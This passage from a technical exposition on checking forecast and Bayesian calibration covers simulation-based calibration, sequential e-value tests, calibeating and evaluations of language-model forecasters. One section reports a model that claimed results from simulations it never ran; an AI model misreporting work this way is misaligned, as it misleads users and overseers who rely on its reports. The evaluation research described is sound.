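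A model of this kind consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the distribution of the unknown quantities, or parameters, before any data arrive. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameters. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the updated distribution of the parameters. In the running example, the parameter is the outcome Y, its prior is N(0, 1), the data are the report, and the posterior is N(x/2, 1/2).

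Few posteriors can be written down like this. Software usually approximates each of the others with a set of draws, but the approximation may be poor or the program may have a bug.

### Simulation-based calibration

A single simulated case gives little evidence about whether the software works. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, illustrate this with the same prior and noise as in the running example. Suppose the true value is 0 and the simulated report is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and variance 1/2, so its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and excludes the true value. A faulty program that used a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise would give an interval from −1.8 to 3.9, which includes the true value.

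Simulation-based calibration (SBC) therefore repeats the test over the whole prior:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the model, using that θ.
3. Run the inference procedure on y to get L posterior draws.
4. Record the rank of θ, which is one plus the number of draws below it.
5. Repeat many times and test whether the ranks are uniform, with the same plots and bands as for real forecasts.

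If the procedure is correct, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely. The proof starts from two ways of writing the joint density of θ and y:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

The left side describes how the evaluator generated the pair, drawing the true value first and then the data. The right side describes an equivalent way to generate it, drawing the data first and then θ from the correct posterior. So for any given dataset, θ and the procedure's L draws are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and θ is equally likely to have any rank among them. Since this holds for every dataset, it also holds across all of them.

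The proof holds only if the draws are independent. Many programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates each draw from the one before, so neighbouring draws are similar. The evaluator should keep only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent. Talts and colleagues also suggest taking 1,023 draws instead of 1,000, because this gives 1,024 possible ranks, which divide evenly into bins.

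### Why ranking the parameters isn't enough

In the running example, ranking the outcome among posterior draws repeats the PIT check on simulated data. It again detects the overconfident forecaster but not the one who ignores the evidence and returns the prior unchanged.

Many researchers concluded that simulation-based calibration (SBC) could never detect a procedure that ignores its data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still describes this inability as a limitation of calibration tests. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) recommend also checking sharpness, since the prior is usually much wider than the posterior.

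Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that the blind spot comes from what evaluators choose to rank. An evaluator can rank any number f(θ, y) calculated from the parameter and the data, instead of θ itself. The proof still works because, for a given dataset, f(θ, y) and the values of f for the L draws are again independent draws from one distribution.

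"Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation: The Choice of Test Quantities Shapes Sensitivity" recommends the joint likelihood, p(y | θ), as a default test quantity. In the running example, values closer to the report have a higher likelihood. The true outcome produced the report, so it tends to lie closer to the report than a random draw from N(0, 1) does. The true outcome has the higher likelihood 70% of the time, but would have it 50% of the time if the updating were correct. A test of the average rank at the 5% level needs only about 15 simulations for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

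Ranking by the likelihood doesn't catch the forecaster that ignores the prior, because its draws from N(x, 1) are typically just as far from the report as the true outcome is. Ranking by the prior density does catch it, because that density is higher for values nearer zero and this forecaster's draws are too spread out. The percentages in the table show how often the true outcome has a higher value of the ranked quantity than a random draw does.

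| Forecaster | Ranking the outcome | Ranking the likelihood | Ranking the prior density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes (50%) | Passes (50%) |
| Evidence-ignoring | Passes | Fails (70%) | Passes (50%) |
| Prior-ignoring | Passes | Passes (50%) | Fails (70%) |
| Overconfident | Fails | Fails (44%) | Fails (44%) |

Modrák and colleagues tested several faulty updating procedures on a model with two correlated parameters. When the procedure returned the prior, ranking the joint likelihood of the data exposed the fault after a handful of simulations. When the procedure ignored one of three data points, this took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20 data points, the joint likelihood showed only a small sign of trouble even after 1,000 simulations, because the posterior was nearly right. Ranking the likelihood of the ignored point alone exposed that fault fairly quickly,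 so an evaluator who suspects that a program skips some of the data should rank the likelihoods of separate parts of the data. The joint likelihood was also the first quantity to expose a procedure that got each parameter right but left out the correlation between them.

A case from a user forum for Stan, a widely used program for fitting Bayesian models, shows the limits of checking the likelihood. The task was to estimate four increasing probabilities that add up to one. One of three proposed programs had an exponent that was off by one. Its results were only somewhat biased, so a casual look would probably not have caught the error. Checking the smallest probability and the prior density revealed it fastest, while checking the likelihood was slow because the mistake affected the prior.

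In theory, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the procedure implies detects every error, but calculating it requires the correct posterior, which the evaluator doesn't have. Testing many hand-picked quantities increases the chance of a false alarm. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, instead train a classifier on the simulations to find a quantity that reveals errors. The classifier's accuracy also gives a measure of how far the procedure's posterior is from the correct one.

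SBC is also easy to confuse with the requirement that updated distributions average to the prior. Modrák and colleagues found the two treated as the same in several papers and constructed posteriors that pass one and fail the other. In the running example, the prior-ignoring forecaster passes SBC on the outcome, but its updated distributions average to N(0, 3) instead of the prior. The forecaster who reverses the sign of every report and states N(−x/2, 1/2) produces distributions that average to the prior but fails SBC.

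### Testing near the real data

Ordinary SBC averages over every dataset the prior considers possible, but an analyst with real data needs the procedure to work for that dataset. A fault in a small region of the prior may hardly affect the average, and opposite faults in two regions can cancel. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, proposed a version that concentrates on parameter values consistent with the real data:

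1. Run the inference procedure on the real data and take a draw θ′ from the resulting posterior.
2. Simulate a further dataset from the model, using θ′.
3. Run the procedure again on the real and simulated data together.
4. Find the rank of θ′ among the new posterior draws.
5. Repeat from new draws θ′ and test whether the ranks are uniform.

SBC also works after conditioning on real data because the posterior after one dataset serves as the prior for the next. The proof for ordinary SBC applies with every distribution conditional on the real data. Suppose the real report in the running example is x = 2. The evaluator draws θ′ from N(1, 1/2), simulates a second report x₂ from N(θ′, 1), and checks θ′ against the posterior given both reports, which has mean (2 + x₂)/3 and variance 1/3.

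The evaluator has to use the procedure under test to produce θ′, so an error in it could affect both updates. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased procedure would still usually fail the test, because its bias is unlikely to stay consistent as data are added.

### Three case studies

Säilynoja and colleagues first tried a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations each. The group means vary around an overall mean with standard deviation τ, and observations vary within each group with standard deviation σ. The model can be programmed in two mathematically equivalent ways. The centred version estimates the group means directly, and the non-centred version estimates how far each one lies from the overall mean, in multiples of τ. Depending on the data, one version or the other gives a posterior with a narrow, funnel-like shape that MCMC has trouble exploring.

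After 500 runs, ordinary SBC showed no visible fault in either version. The researchers then ran posterior SBC 500 times on each of two artificial datasets, with values of τ and σ from the edges of the prior.

| Dataset | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ a lot, little variation within them (τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06) | No fault | Upper tails too thin for the overall mean and τ |
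| Groups differ little, much variation within them (τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96) | τ often too high | Within the bands, with a hint that τ is too high |

An analyst relying on ordinary SBC could have chosen either program and got a distorted posterior. The software did give warnings. In ordinary SBC, for example, 12% of the centred version's runs triggered one about possible bias. But such warnings don't show which parameter is wrong or in which direction, and some inference methods have no comparable warnings.

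The second case study had the opposite result. It fitted the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which lynxes multiply when hares are plentiful and hares decline when there are many lynxes, to the numbers of snowshoe hare and Canada lynx pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920. In ordinary SBC, the ranks of the separate parameters looked fine but those of the joint likelihood fell outside their band, while in posterior SBC there was no sign of a problem.

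The ordinary check failed because the broad priors allowed combinations of parameters that the real data rule out. Many simulated populations didn't rise and fall in cycles, and fitting them was slow and unreliable. Ordinary SBC took about 94 seconds per run (6.5 hours for 250 runs), while posterior SBC took about 18 seconds per run (2.5 hours for 500 runs). An analyst who saw only the ordinary check might have spent time repairing a program that already worked for the pelt data.

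In the third case, the researchers did the inference with a neural network, which they trained on simulated pairs of parameters and data until it could produce posterior draws for a new dataset almost instantly. This approach is known as amortised inference. Repeating the inference hundreds of times then takes only seconds. However, such networks lack the diagnostics available for MCMC, and they may fail if the real data differ from the training simulations.

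The networks estimated two models of how people make decisions, using behaviour and brain recordings. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both. On two real datasets, posterior SBC found a minor fault in the first model's network for one dataset and none for the other. The second model's network was badly miscalibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see. Posterior SBC roughly doubles the amount of data, so the researchers had also checked that ordinary SBC was satisfactory at the larger size. Otherwise, this miscalibration might only have meant that the network couldn't handle larger datasets.

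Säilynoja and colleagues call passing posterior SBC necessary but not sufficient, and the prior-ignoring forecaster shows why. After one report it states N(x, 1), and after two it would naturally state a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance 1/2. Someone who began with no prior information and applied Bayes' rule correctly would state the same distributions, so the forecaster would pass posterior SBC whatever quantity the evaluator ranked. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model's code is correct and look for failures of the algorithm. For a program that may have left out its prior, the evaluator still needs ordinary SBC with the prior density.

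### Correcting the posterior by simulation

If SBC shows that a procedure's intervals are too narrow, the evaluator can use the same simulations to widen them. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, propose measuring how far each true value lies from the posterior mean:

z = (true value − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation.

If the procedure is correct, z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the simulations. If the standard deviation of z is s, the analyst runs the procedure on the real data and stretches the posterior around its mean by a factor of s. In the running example, this has the same effect as recalibrating with pooled PITs. It corrects the overconfident forecaster, for whom s is √2, and leaves the other two faulty forecasters unchanged.

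Cai and colleagues first tested the correction method on posteriors they had deliberately made three times too narrow, and estimated a correction factor of 3.08. They then applied it to a textbook model of coaching effects in eight schools, fitted with variational inference, a fast approximation. From 1,000 simulations, they estimated a correction factor of 2.48 for the overall effect. After the correction, 91% of true values fell inside the 90% intervals.

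However, the correct posteriors were only about twice as wide as the approximate ones, and the correction widened the intervals by more than that. The extra width made up for errors in the approximation's centre, which was too high in some simulations and too low in others. The corrected intervals therefore have the right coverage on average without matching the correct posterior for any particular dataset.

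It is tempting to focus this correction on the real data by drawing the true values from the posterior instead of the prior. Cai and colleagues show that, if nothing else changes, this can damage a posterior that was already right. Take the correct forecaster after a report x:

1. The true values come from N(x/2, 1/2), so the simulated reports centre on x/2.
2. The procedure sees only the simulated report and moves halfway from zero towards it, so its estimates centre on x/4.
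3. The true values are therefore x/4 above the estimates on average, and their variance around that gap is 3/8.
4. A correction for both centre and width changes the forecast from N(x/2, 1/2) to N(3x/4, 3/8).

When the report indicates 3.2%, the forecast rises from 3.0% to 3.1% and its standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.12 percentage points. The updated forecast is too close to the report and too confident. Posterior SBC avoids this because its second update uses both the real and the simulated data.

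Cai and colleagues think the simpler approach could still work for hierarchical models with many groups, where draws for the existing groups look much like draws from the prior. They also describe a method from Savitsky and Gershunskaya's *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2026), which uses the posterior as the new prior in both steps and then adjusts the original intervals. How best to use the real data in such corrections is still an open question.

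### Language models in simulated worlds

Simulation can also test a language model's updates if the evaluator tells the model the rules of the simulated world. When those rules are simple enough for the evaluator to calculate the correct posterior, the evaluator can compare the model's updated distribution with it directly instead of ranking draws.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built artificial worlds in which a model must identify a protein. Each world has eight invented classes of protein and six possible experiments, with randomly chosen probabilities for their results. The model receives the prior, all the probabilities and the results so far, and assigns a probability to each class. The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answers from the correct posterior over 40 runs of up to six experiments.

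Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that support it nearly matched the correct posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

In a harder version, the likelihood has no exact formula. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but then reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. An evaluator should therefore test a model with the tools it will have in use and check that it actually ran any calculation it reports.

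### What a pass means

Passing simulation-based calibration (SBC) is evidence that the simulator, the program that describes the model, and the algorithm that fits the model all agree. It doesn't show that the simulator resembles the world, because the simulator generated every true value and every dataset in the test.

For example, the forecaster who overestimated the correlation between reports and inflation would pass SBC with any test quantity, because the simulated reports would have the assumed correlation.

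This limit matters more when software also writes the model. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes candidate simulators and a neural network estimates their parameters. In 200 SBC cases on a damped oscillator, such as a spring that gradually stops bouncing, the network's intervals were only slightly too narrow. The paper notes that this result is evidence of the network's calibration only when training and test data come from the same simulator. It doesn't show that posteriors are calibrated when the language model got the simulator wrong.

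Talts and colleagues recommend testing the model itself with posterior predictive checks, which simulate new data from the fitted model and look for features that differ from the real data. Säilynoja and colleagues caution that these checks use the real data twice, to fit the model and to judge it, which can make the fit look better than it is. Checking the forecast against outcomes that arrive after it was made avoids this problem.

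## Monitoring calibration as outcomes arrive

A central bank that forecasts inflation every month will probably check its record every month too, to learn quickly if the forecasts go wrong. But the tests in the earlier sections assume that the evaluator fixed the number of cases in advance and looked at the result once.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated forecaster. The chance is higher if the evaluator repeats the test as data arrive and stops at the first significant result. For a test based on an average, it is about 19% if the test is run ten times at equal intervals and 37% if it is run 100 times. An evaluator who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually reject a calibrated forecaster. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

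Waiting until the end avoids these false alarms but can hide faults that change over time. Suppose a forecaster states half the correct variance for five years, then twice the correct variance for the next five. In the first period, 18.2% of the PITs (the forecast's cumulative probability at each outcome) fall in the lowest tenth, and in the second only 3.5% do. Over the whole decade the share is 10.9%, and every bar of a ten-bin histogram is between 8.8% and 10.9%, so the histogram looks almost flat even though the stated variance was wrong every month. Splitting the record in the middle would expose the fault, but choosing the split after seeing the data brings back the risk of a false alarm.

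### Betting against the forecaster

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an expected value of at most one if the hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a one-unit bet. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses such bets to monitor forecasts. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets it against the forecaster on the next outcome, and then bets whatever comes back on the following one. The forecaster's probabilities set the odds, so the evaluator can't expect to make money if the forecaster is calibrated.

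Take a forecaster who states 90% intervals, and an evaluator who suspects that 25% of outcomes miss them. Each outcome multiplies the evaluator's total by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability under the forecast:

miss: 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5, hit: 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.833.

If the intervals are calibrated, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.833 = 1. The evaluator can change the bet each month but must choose it before seeing the outcome.

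If the forecaster is calibrated, the probability that the running total ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). To see why for α = 0.05, suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the total reaches 20. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into profitable ones, so the expected final total is at most 1. If the total had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, its expected final value would exceed 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is impossible. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every outcome and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

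The overconfident forecaster in the running example misses 24.5% of the time. The logarithm of the total then grows on average by

0.245 × ln 2.5 + 0.755 × ln 0.833 = 0.087

per outcome. At that rate it reaches ln 20, or 3.0, after about 35 outcomes, though luck can easily halve or double that number. Against a calibrated forecaster, the same average is −0.073, so the total typically shrinks by about 7% per outcome.

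If the evaluator bets too aggressively, the total can shrink even when the forecaster is overconfident. With a bet on a miss rate of 50%, a miss multiplies the total by 5 and a hit multiplies it by 0.556, so the total's logarithm falls by 0.05 per outcome on average for this overconfident forecaster. The total also shrinks if the evaluator bets that there will be too many misses but the forecaster's intervals are too wide. A low total is therefore not evidence of calibration.

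### Bets on PITs and ranks

Interval misses use only part of each forecast. Arnold and colleagues instead bet on the PIT, z, using a beta density:

E = z^(a−1) × (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If the PIT is uniform, the expected value of E is the area under this curve, which is one. The numbers a and b set the direction of the bet. Values below 1 give a U-shape, which pays off against overconfidence. Values above 1 give a hump, which pays off against excessive caution, and unequal values give a bet on bias. With a = b = 1/2, for example, a PIT of 0.02 multiplies the total by 2.3 and a PIT of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64.

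After each outcome, the method finds the values of a and b that best fit all PITs so far and uses them for the next bet, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess them. It sets the first ten e-values to 1 while it gathers data.

When the forecast is a set of samples, the evaluator bets on the outcome's rank among the draws. With ten draws, each rank has a 1/11 chance under calibration, so if the evaluator estimates a 20% chance for the lowest rank from past ranks, its next occurrence multiplies the total by 11 × 0.2 = 2.2. When the forecast is a set of quantiles, the evaluator knows only a range for the PIT, such as 0.30 to 0.35. The evaluator therefore makes two bets, one that gains if the lower ends of these ranges are too high and one that gains if the upper ends are too low, and averages their e-values.

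In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that beta e-values were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting a wrong spread and worse at detecting bias. The e-value test could stop as soon as the e-value reached 20. An evaluator who looked only at the final e-value would detect fewer faults than with an ordinary test.

The highest total matters because later outcomes can bring the total back down close to zero. Arnold and colleagues tested one-day-ahead wind forecasts for Schwerin in northern Germany, using a more flexible curve in place of the beta density. By the end of 2011 the total had passed 10 million. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias then changed, so bets based on the earlier PITs began to lose. The final total was close to zero, and the PIT histogram for the whole period looked close to uniform. The alarm is still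 valid, because the total for a calibrated forecaster has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever getting that high.

Bets on the PIT alone can't detect the evidence-ignoring and prior-ignoring forecasters, but an evaluator who has the reports can bet on how the PIT varies with them. For the evidence-ignoring forecaster, 75% of PITs are above one half after high reports, and 75% are below it after low ones. A bet on this pattern multiplies the total by 1.5 when the pattern holds and by 0.5 when it fails. At the average growth rate, the total reaches 20 after about 23 outcomes. The prior-ignoring forecaster shows the opposite pattern. An evaluator who doesn't know which fault to expect can put half a unit on each pattern, which delays the alarm to about 28 outcomes.

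### Forecasts several months ahead

If a model forecasts inflation three months ahead and does so every month, its forecasts overlap. One oil shock can make three forecasts in a row miss, even if the model is calibrated. Multiplying the three results would count the same shock three times.

Arnold and colleagues therefore split forecasts made h months ahead into h series, each containing every h-th forecast, and keep a separate total for each. They average the highest value each total has reached so far, and raise an alarm when this average reaches e × ln(h) / α, where e is about 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 60 for three-month-ahead forecasts and 135 for twelve-month-ahead forecasts, compared with 20 for one-month-ahead forecasts. Each series also has only 1/h of the data, so the test loses power at long horizons.

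### Inflation forecasts in three economies

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to nine models that forecast annual inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Their records end in April 2025 and contain 470 monthly forecasts for the United States (from 1986), 305 for Switzerland (from 2000) and 175 for the euro area (from 2010). They re-estimated every model each month using only data from earlier months. However, they took all the data from 2025 versions of the series, so the models may have used revised figures that were unavailable to forecasters at the time.

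The table shows the highest total each of six models reached for one-month-ahead forecasts. The number in brackets is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record. Grob and colleagues treat a total of about 100 as a clear rejection.

| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the latest figure | 1,900 (0.16) | 1,200 (0.66) | 2 (0.20) |
| Autoregression on past inflation | 18,000 (0.26) | 200 (0.52) | 1 (0.11) |
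| Average of the last 20 months | 2 × 10³⁴ (below 0.01) | 3 × 10⁷ (0.15) | 3 × 10⁹ (0.02) |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 6 × 10³⁰ (0.31) | 5 × 10²⁹ (0.16) | 20,000 (0.97) |
| Dynamic factor model | 97,000 (0.10) | 2 × 10⁷ (0.82) | 1 (0.06) |
| Random forest | 5 × 10¹⁴ (below 0.01) | 110 (below 0.01) | 1 × 10⁷ (below 0.01) |

The Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict about 20 economic series together, were overconfident. Grob and colleagues tested three versions, and the table shows the worst of them. The evidence against them grew mainly during the 2008–2009 financial crisis in the United States and during the 2021–2022 inflation surge in the euro area. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the evidence against each version rose above 100 in all three economies, but the full-sample test rejected none of them.

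The dynamic factor model, which summarises many series in a few common factors, tied for the best average CRPS for the euro area one month ahead. Its betting total stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about 20 million, because its forecasts were too narrow in 2022 and 2023. In the United States, the same model's total rose in the 1990s, when its forecasts were too wide, and fell in the early 2000s, when they were too narrow but the bets were still on them being too wide.

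The contrast with the full-sample test is partly due to the choice of test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak at detecting a wrong spread, the main fault of the vector autoregressions, and a different full-sample test might have caught it. At longer horizons, the full-sample test sometimes rejected models that the e-values did not. For the no-change forecast of US inflation twelve months ahead, its p-value was 0.003, while the e-value never rose above 40. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent cases, and these forecasts overlap by eleven months, so that p-value may be too small.

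Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models such as no-change forecasts and autoregressions were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons, but their results for one-month-ahead forecasts support this only in Switzerland.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can pass calibration tests indefinitely without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against an adversary who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make the forecasts miscalibrated by working out each one in advance, then making it rain whenever the stated probability is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the adversary does.

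Randomising helps because the adversary must choose the weather without knowing which forecast will come up. For example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, rain will follow both forecasts about equally often.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the adversary's strategy. A forecaster who knew the strategy could be calibrated by stating the true probability of rain each day. The minimax theorem says that, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who can achieve a result against each known strategy can also achieve it with one randomised strategy against all of them. Hart shows that N³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. An error of 0.1 therefore takes up to 1,000 periods, or 83 years of monthly forecasts, and an error of 0.01 takes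 up to a million periods.

Later work extended the result to betting tests, showing that for any betting strategy, a randomising forecaster can keep the evaluator's total from growing without limit. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that the existence of calibrated algorithms can be seen as bad news, because an uninformed meteorologist can imitate an expert, or as good news, because some long-run prediction is possible in any environment.

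Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that evaluators should not judge expertise by calibration alone. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores (here the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome) are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster who alternates between 75% and 25% isn't calibrated but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and scores 0.0625. Such discrimination requires knowledge of the weather. Evaluators can meet this objection by requiring both calibration and discrimination, which a proper score measures together.

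### Gaining calibration without losing knowledge

A forecaster with real knowledge could become calibrated by switching to a randomising procedure, but the new forecasts would not use that knowledge. Foster and Hart show that a method they call calibeating avoids this loss. It achieves a Brier score lower than the forecaster's by at least the part that comes from miscalibration, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time.

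The simplest version replaces each forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score on such days by 0.3² = 0.09. The method uses only past outcomes and works even if the weather follows no stable pattern.

Having to learn these averages reduces the improvement in score only slightly. The n-th outcome in a group moves the group's average by at most 1/n, so the total reduction for each group grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. With 11 possible forecasts (0%, 10% and so on) and 1,000 days, the average score falls short of the full improvement by at most 0.06. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a randomised version is also guaranteed to be calibrated.

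These guarantees are for the squared error, but Foster and Hart also gave a version for the log score. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) extends calibeating to any proper score for which a suitable learning algorithm exists, by running a separate copy of the algorithm for each value the original forecaster states. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that works for several families of scores at once, including the log score and the squared error.

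Success under one proper score doesn't guarantee success under the others, however. In *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the squared error is also calibrated under every bounded proper score, but that the same is not true of calibeating. Their counterexample has ten days and two forecasters, both perfectly calibrated:

| | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 |
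|---|---|---|
| Rain (1) or no rain (0) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| First forecaster | 20% every day | 80% every day |
| Second forecaster | 100%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 100%, 0% |

The second forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the first. Under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule, the first forecaster is slightly better, 0.1754 against 0.1757. The first forecaster's advantage is larger for someone who only needs to guess whether it will rain. That person would be wrong on two days out of ten if they followed the first forecaster, but would expect to be wrong on three if they followed the second, because they would have to guess on the six 50% days.

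Grouping the days by both forecasts reveals the second forecaster's fault. It rained on none of the three days when the first forecaster said 20% and the second said 50%, and on all three days when the first said 80% and the second said 50%. Foster and Hart prove that if the second forecaster is calibrated within every such combination, calibeating holds under every bounded proper score. A decision-maker could then ignore the first forecaster without losing anything.

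An evaluator can apply the same check to updates, using the model's earlier forecasts in place of the first forecaster's. Suppose a model has updated many probabilities to 70%, some from 50% and others from 90%. The events should happen 70% of the time in both groups. If they happen more often in the group that started at 90%, the model gave too little weight to its earlier forecasts.

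## How AI forecasts behave when information is added

Published tests of AI forecasts usually include only one or two of the checks described so far, and few score forecasts on the same questions before and after new information arrives. In these tests, language models often state numerical ranges that are too narrow. More information can also help a model separate likely events from unlikely ones while making its probabilities less reliable.

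### Ninety per cent intervals on 1,000 questions

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver market's deficit in 2025. The correct answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training cutoff. Each model answered with the question alone, then with a short background text added, and then with the added ability to search about 320,000 older news articles. The results date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

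With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained 79.1% of outcomes, the highest share of any model. Grok 4's contained 76.4%, GPT-5.4's 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%, the lowest. GPT-5.4's result is close to the overconfident forecaster's 75.5% in the running example. If the models' errors were normally distributed, Gemini's intervals would have to be about 31% wider to contain 90% of outcomes, and DeepSeek's about 89% wider. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall.

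The answers range from single digits to billions, so Qin and Andriushchenko applied the interval score to their logarithms. For a 90% interval, the score is ln(upper/lower), plus 20 times the logarithmic distance from the outcome to the nearest bound if the outcome falls outside the interval. An interval from 100 to 200 scores 0.69 if the outcome is 150 and 2.60 if it is 220. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. An interval that contains the outcome scores that high only if its upper bound is about 1,500 times its lower bound, so misses probably account for much of the average. The score requires positive numbers, so it is unsuitable for inflation, which can be negative.

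Background text generally improved both coverage and the interval score. Search brought further gains, mainly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. For two leading models, however, published coverage was lower with search than with background text. GPT-5.1 covered 76% to 78% of outcomes with background text, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5 covered 70% to 73% with background text and 68.0% with search. These gaps are small, and some of the percentages can't come from a full set of 1,000 questions, so the two settings may not have used exactly the same ones.

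The wording of the request mattered more. When the prompt asked for an interval without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2%. Asking for a 90% interval raised coverage to 75.3% and improved the log interval score from 11.44 to 7.32. Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. An interval with no stated probability can't be miscalibrated, so the lower figures show only that the models choose narrower ranges when the prompt doesn't specify one. Models also widened their intervals too little when asked for more confidence, so the shortfall was larger at 95% than at 80%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes the same pattern for rough estimates of known quantities, where coverage often levelled off well below the requested level.

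Coverage also fell as the quantities grew. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. This comparison groups questions by their outcomes, which can make even a correct forecaster look overconfident. The rough size of an answer is usually clear from the question, so the effect may be small. Grouping by the models' stated medians would avoid the problem, and the medians could also be used to check for bias. Qin and Andriushchenko collected medians but tested only the intervals.

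### Why coverage fell as models searched more

The models' intervals contained about 86% of outcomes when they searched once and about 65% when they searched five times. The models decided when to stop searching, so they may have searched more on harder questions, and the drop doesn't show that reading more news makes them overconfident. For example, one search could settle how many deaths officials would confirm by October 2025 in the Air India crash of that June, because news reports from the summer already gave the answer. The answer to the question about the silver deficit was harder to find.

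Suppose models search only once on easy questions and get 86% coverage. On hard questions they search five times, and coverage rises from 55% after the first search to 65% after the fifth. Coverage would then appear to fall from 86% to 65% with more searching, even though the extra searches raised it by 10 points on the hard questions. Qin and Andriushchenko also think difficulty is the likely explanation.

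In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), the forecasting model EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

To measure the effect of searching, an evaluator needs an interval from every model after every step, even on questions where the model would have stopped searching. But asking for interim answers may change the final one. A cleaner design is to assign each run a random number of searches and ask only for the final interval.

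The evaluator can then compare coverage on the same questions. Only questions where the result changed provide evidence. If four extra searches turn 80 hits into misses and 50 misses into hits, coverage on 1,000 questions falls by 3 points, and the test statistic is

(80 − 50) / √(80 + 50) = 2.6.

The fall would be significant at the 5% level.

### The same questions with less and more information

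*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) comes close to this design for probabilities of events. Two trained forecasting models recorded a probability at each stage of their research on 408 questions from three collections. The average Brier score generally improved from the first stage to the last, though not at every stage (November 2026). One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. After finding a daily high of $189.33, a model put the probability at 98%. It then found that only prices after the question opened would count, so the correct revision depended on reading the rules rather than estimating the strength of the evidence.

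News can make small models' forecasts worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (September 2026), Lu and Zhang gave two models 500 resolved questions with and without retrieved news articles. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column gives the chance that a model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't.

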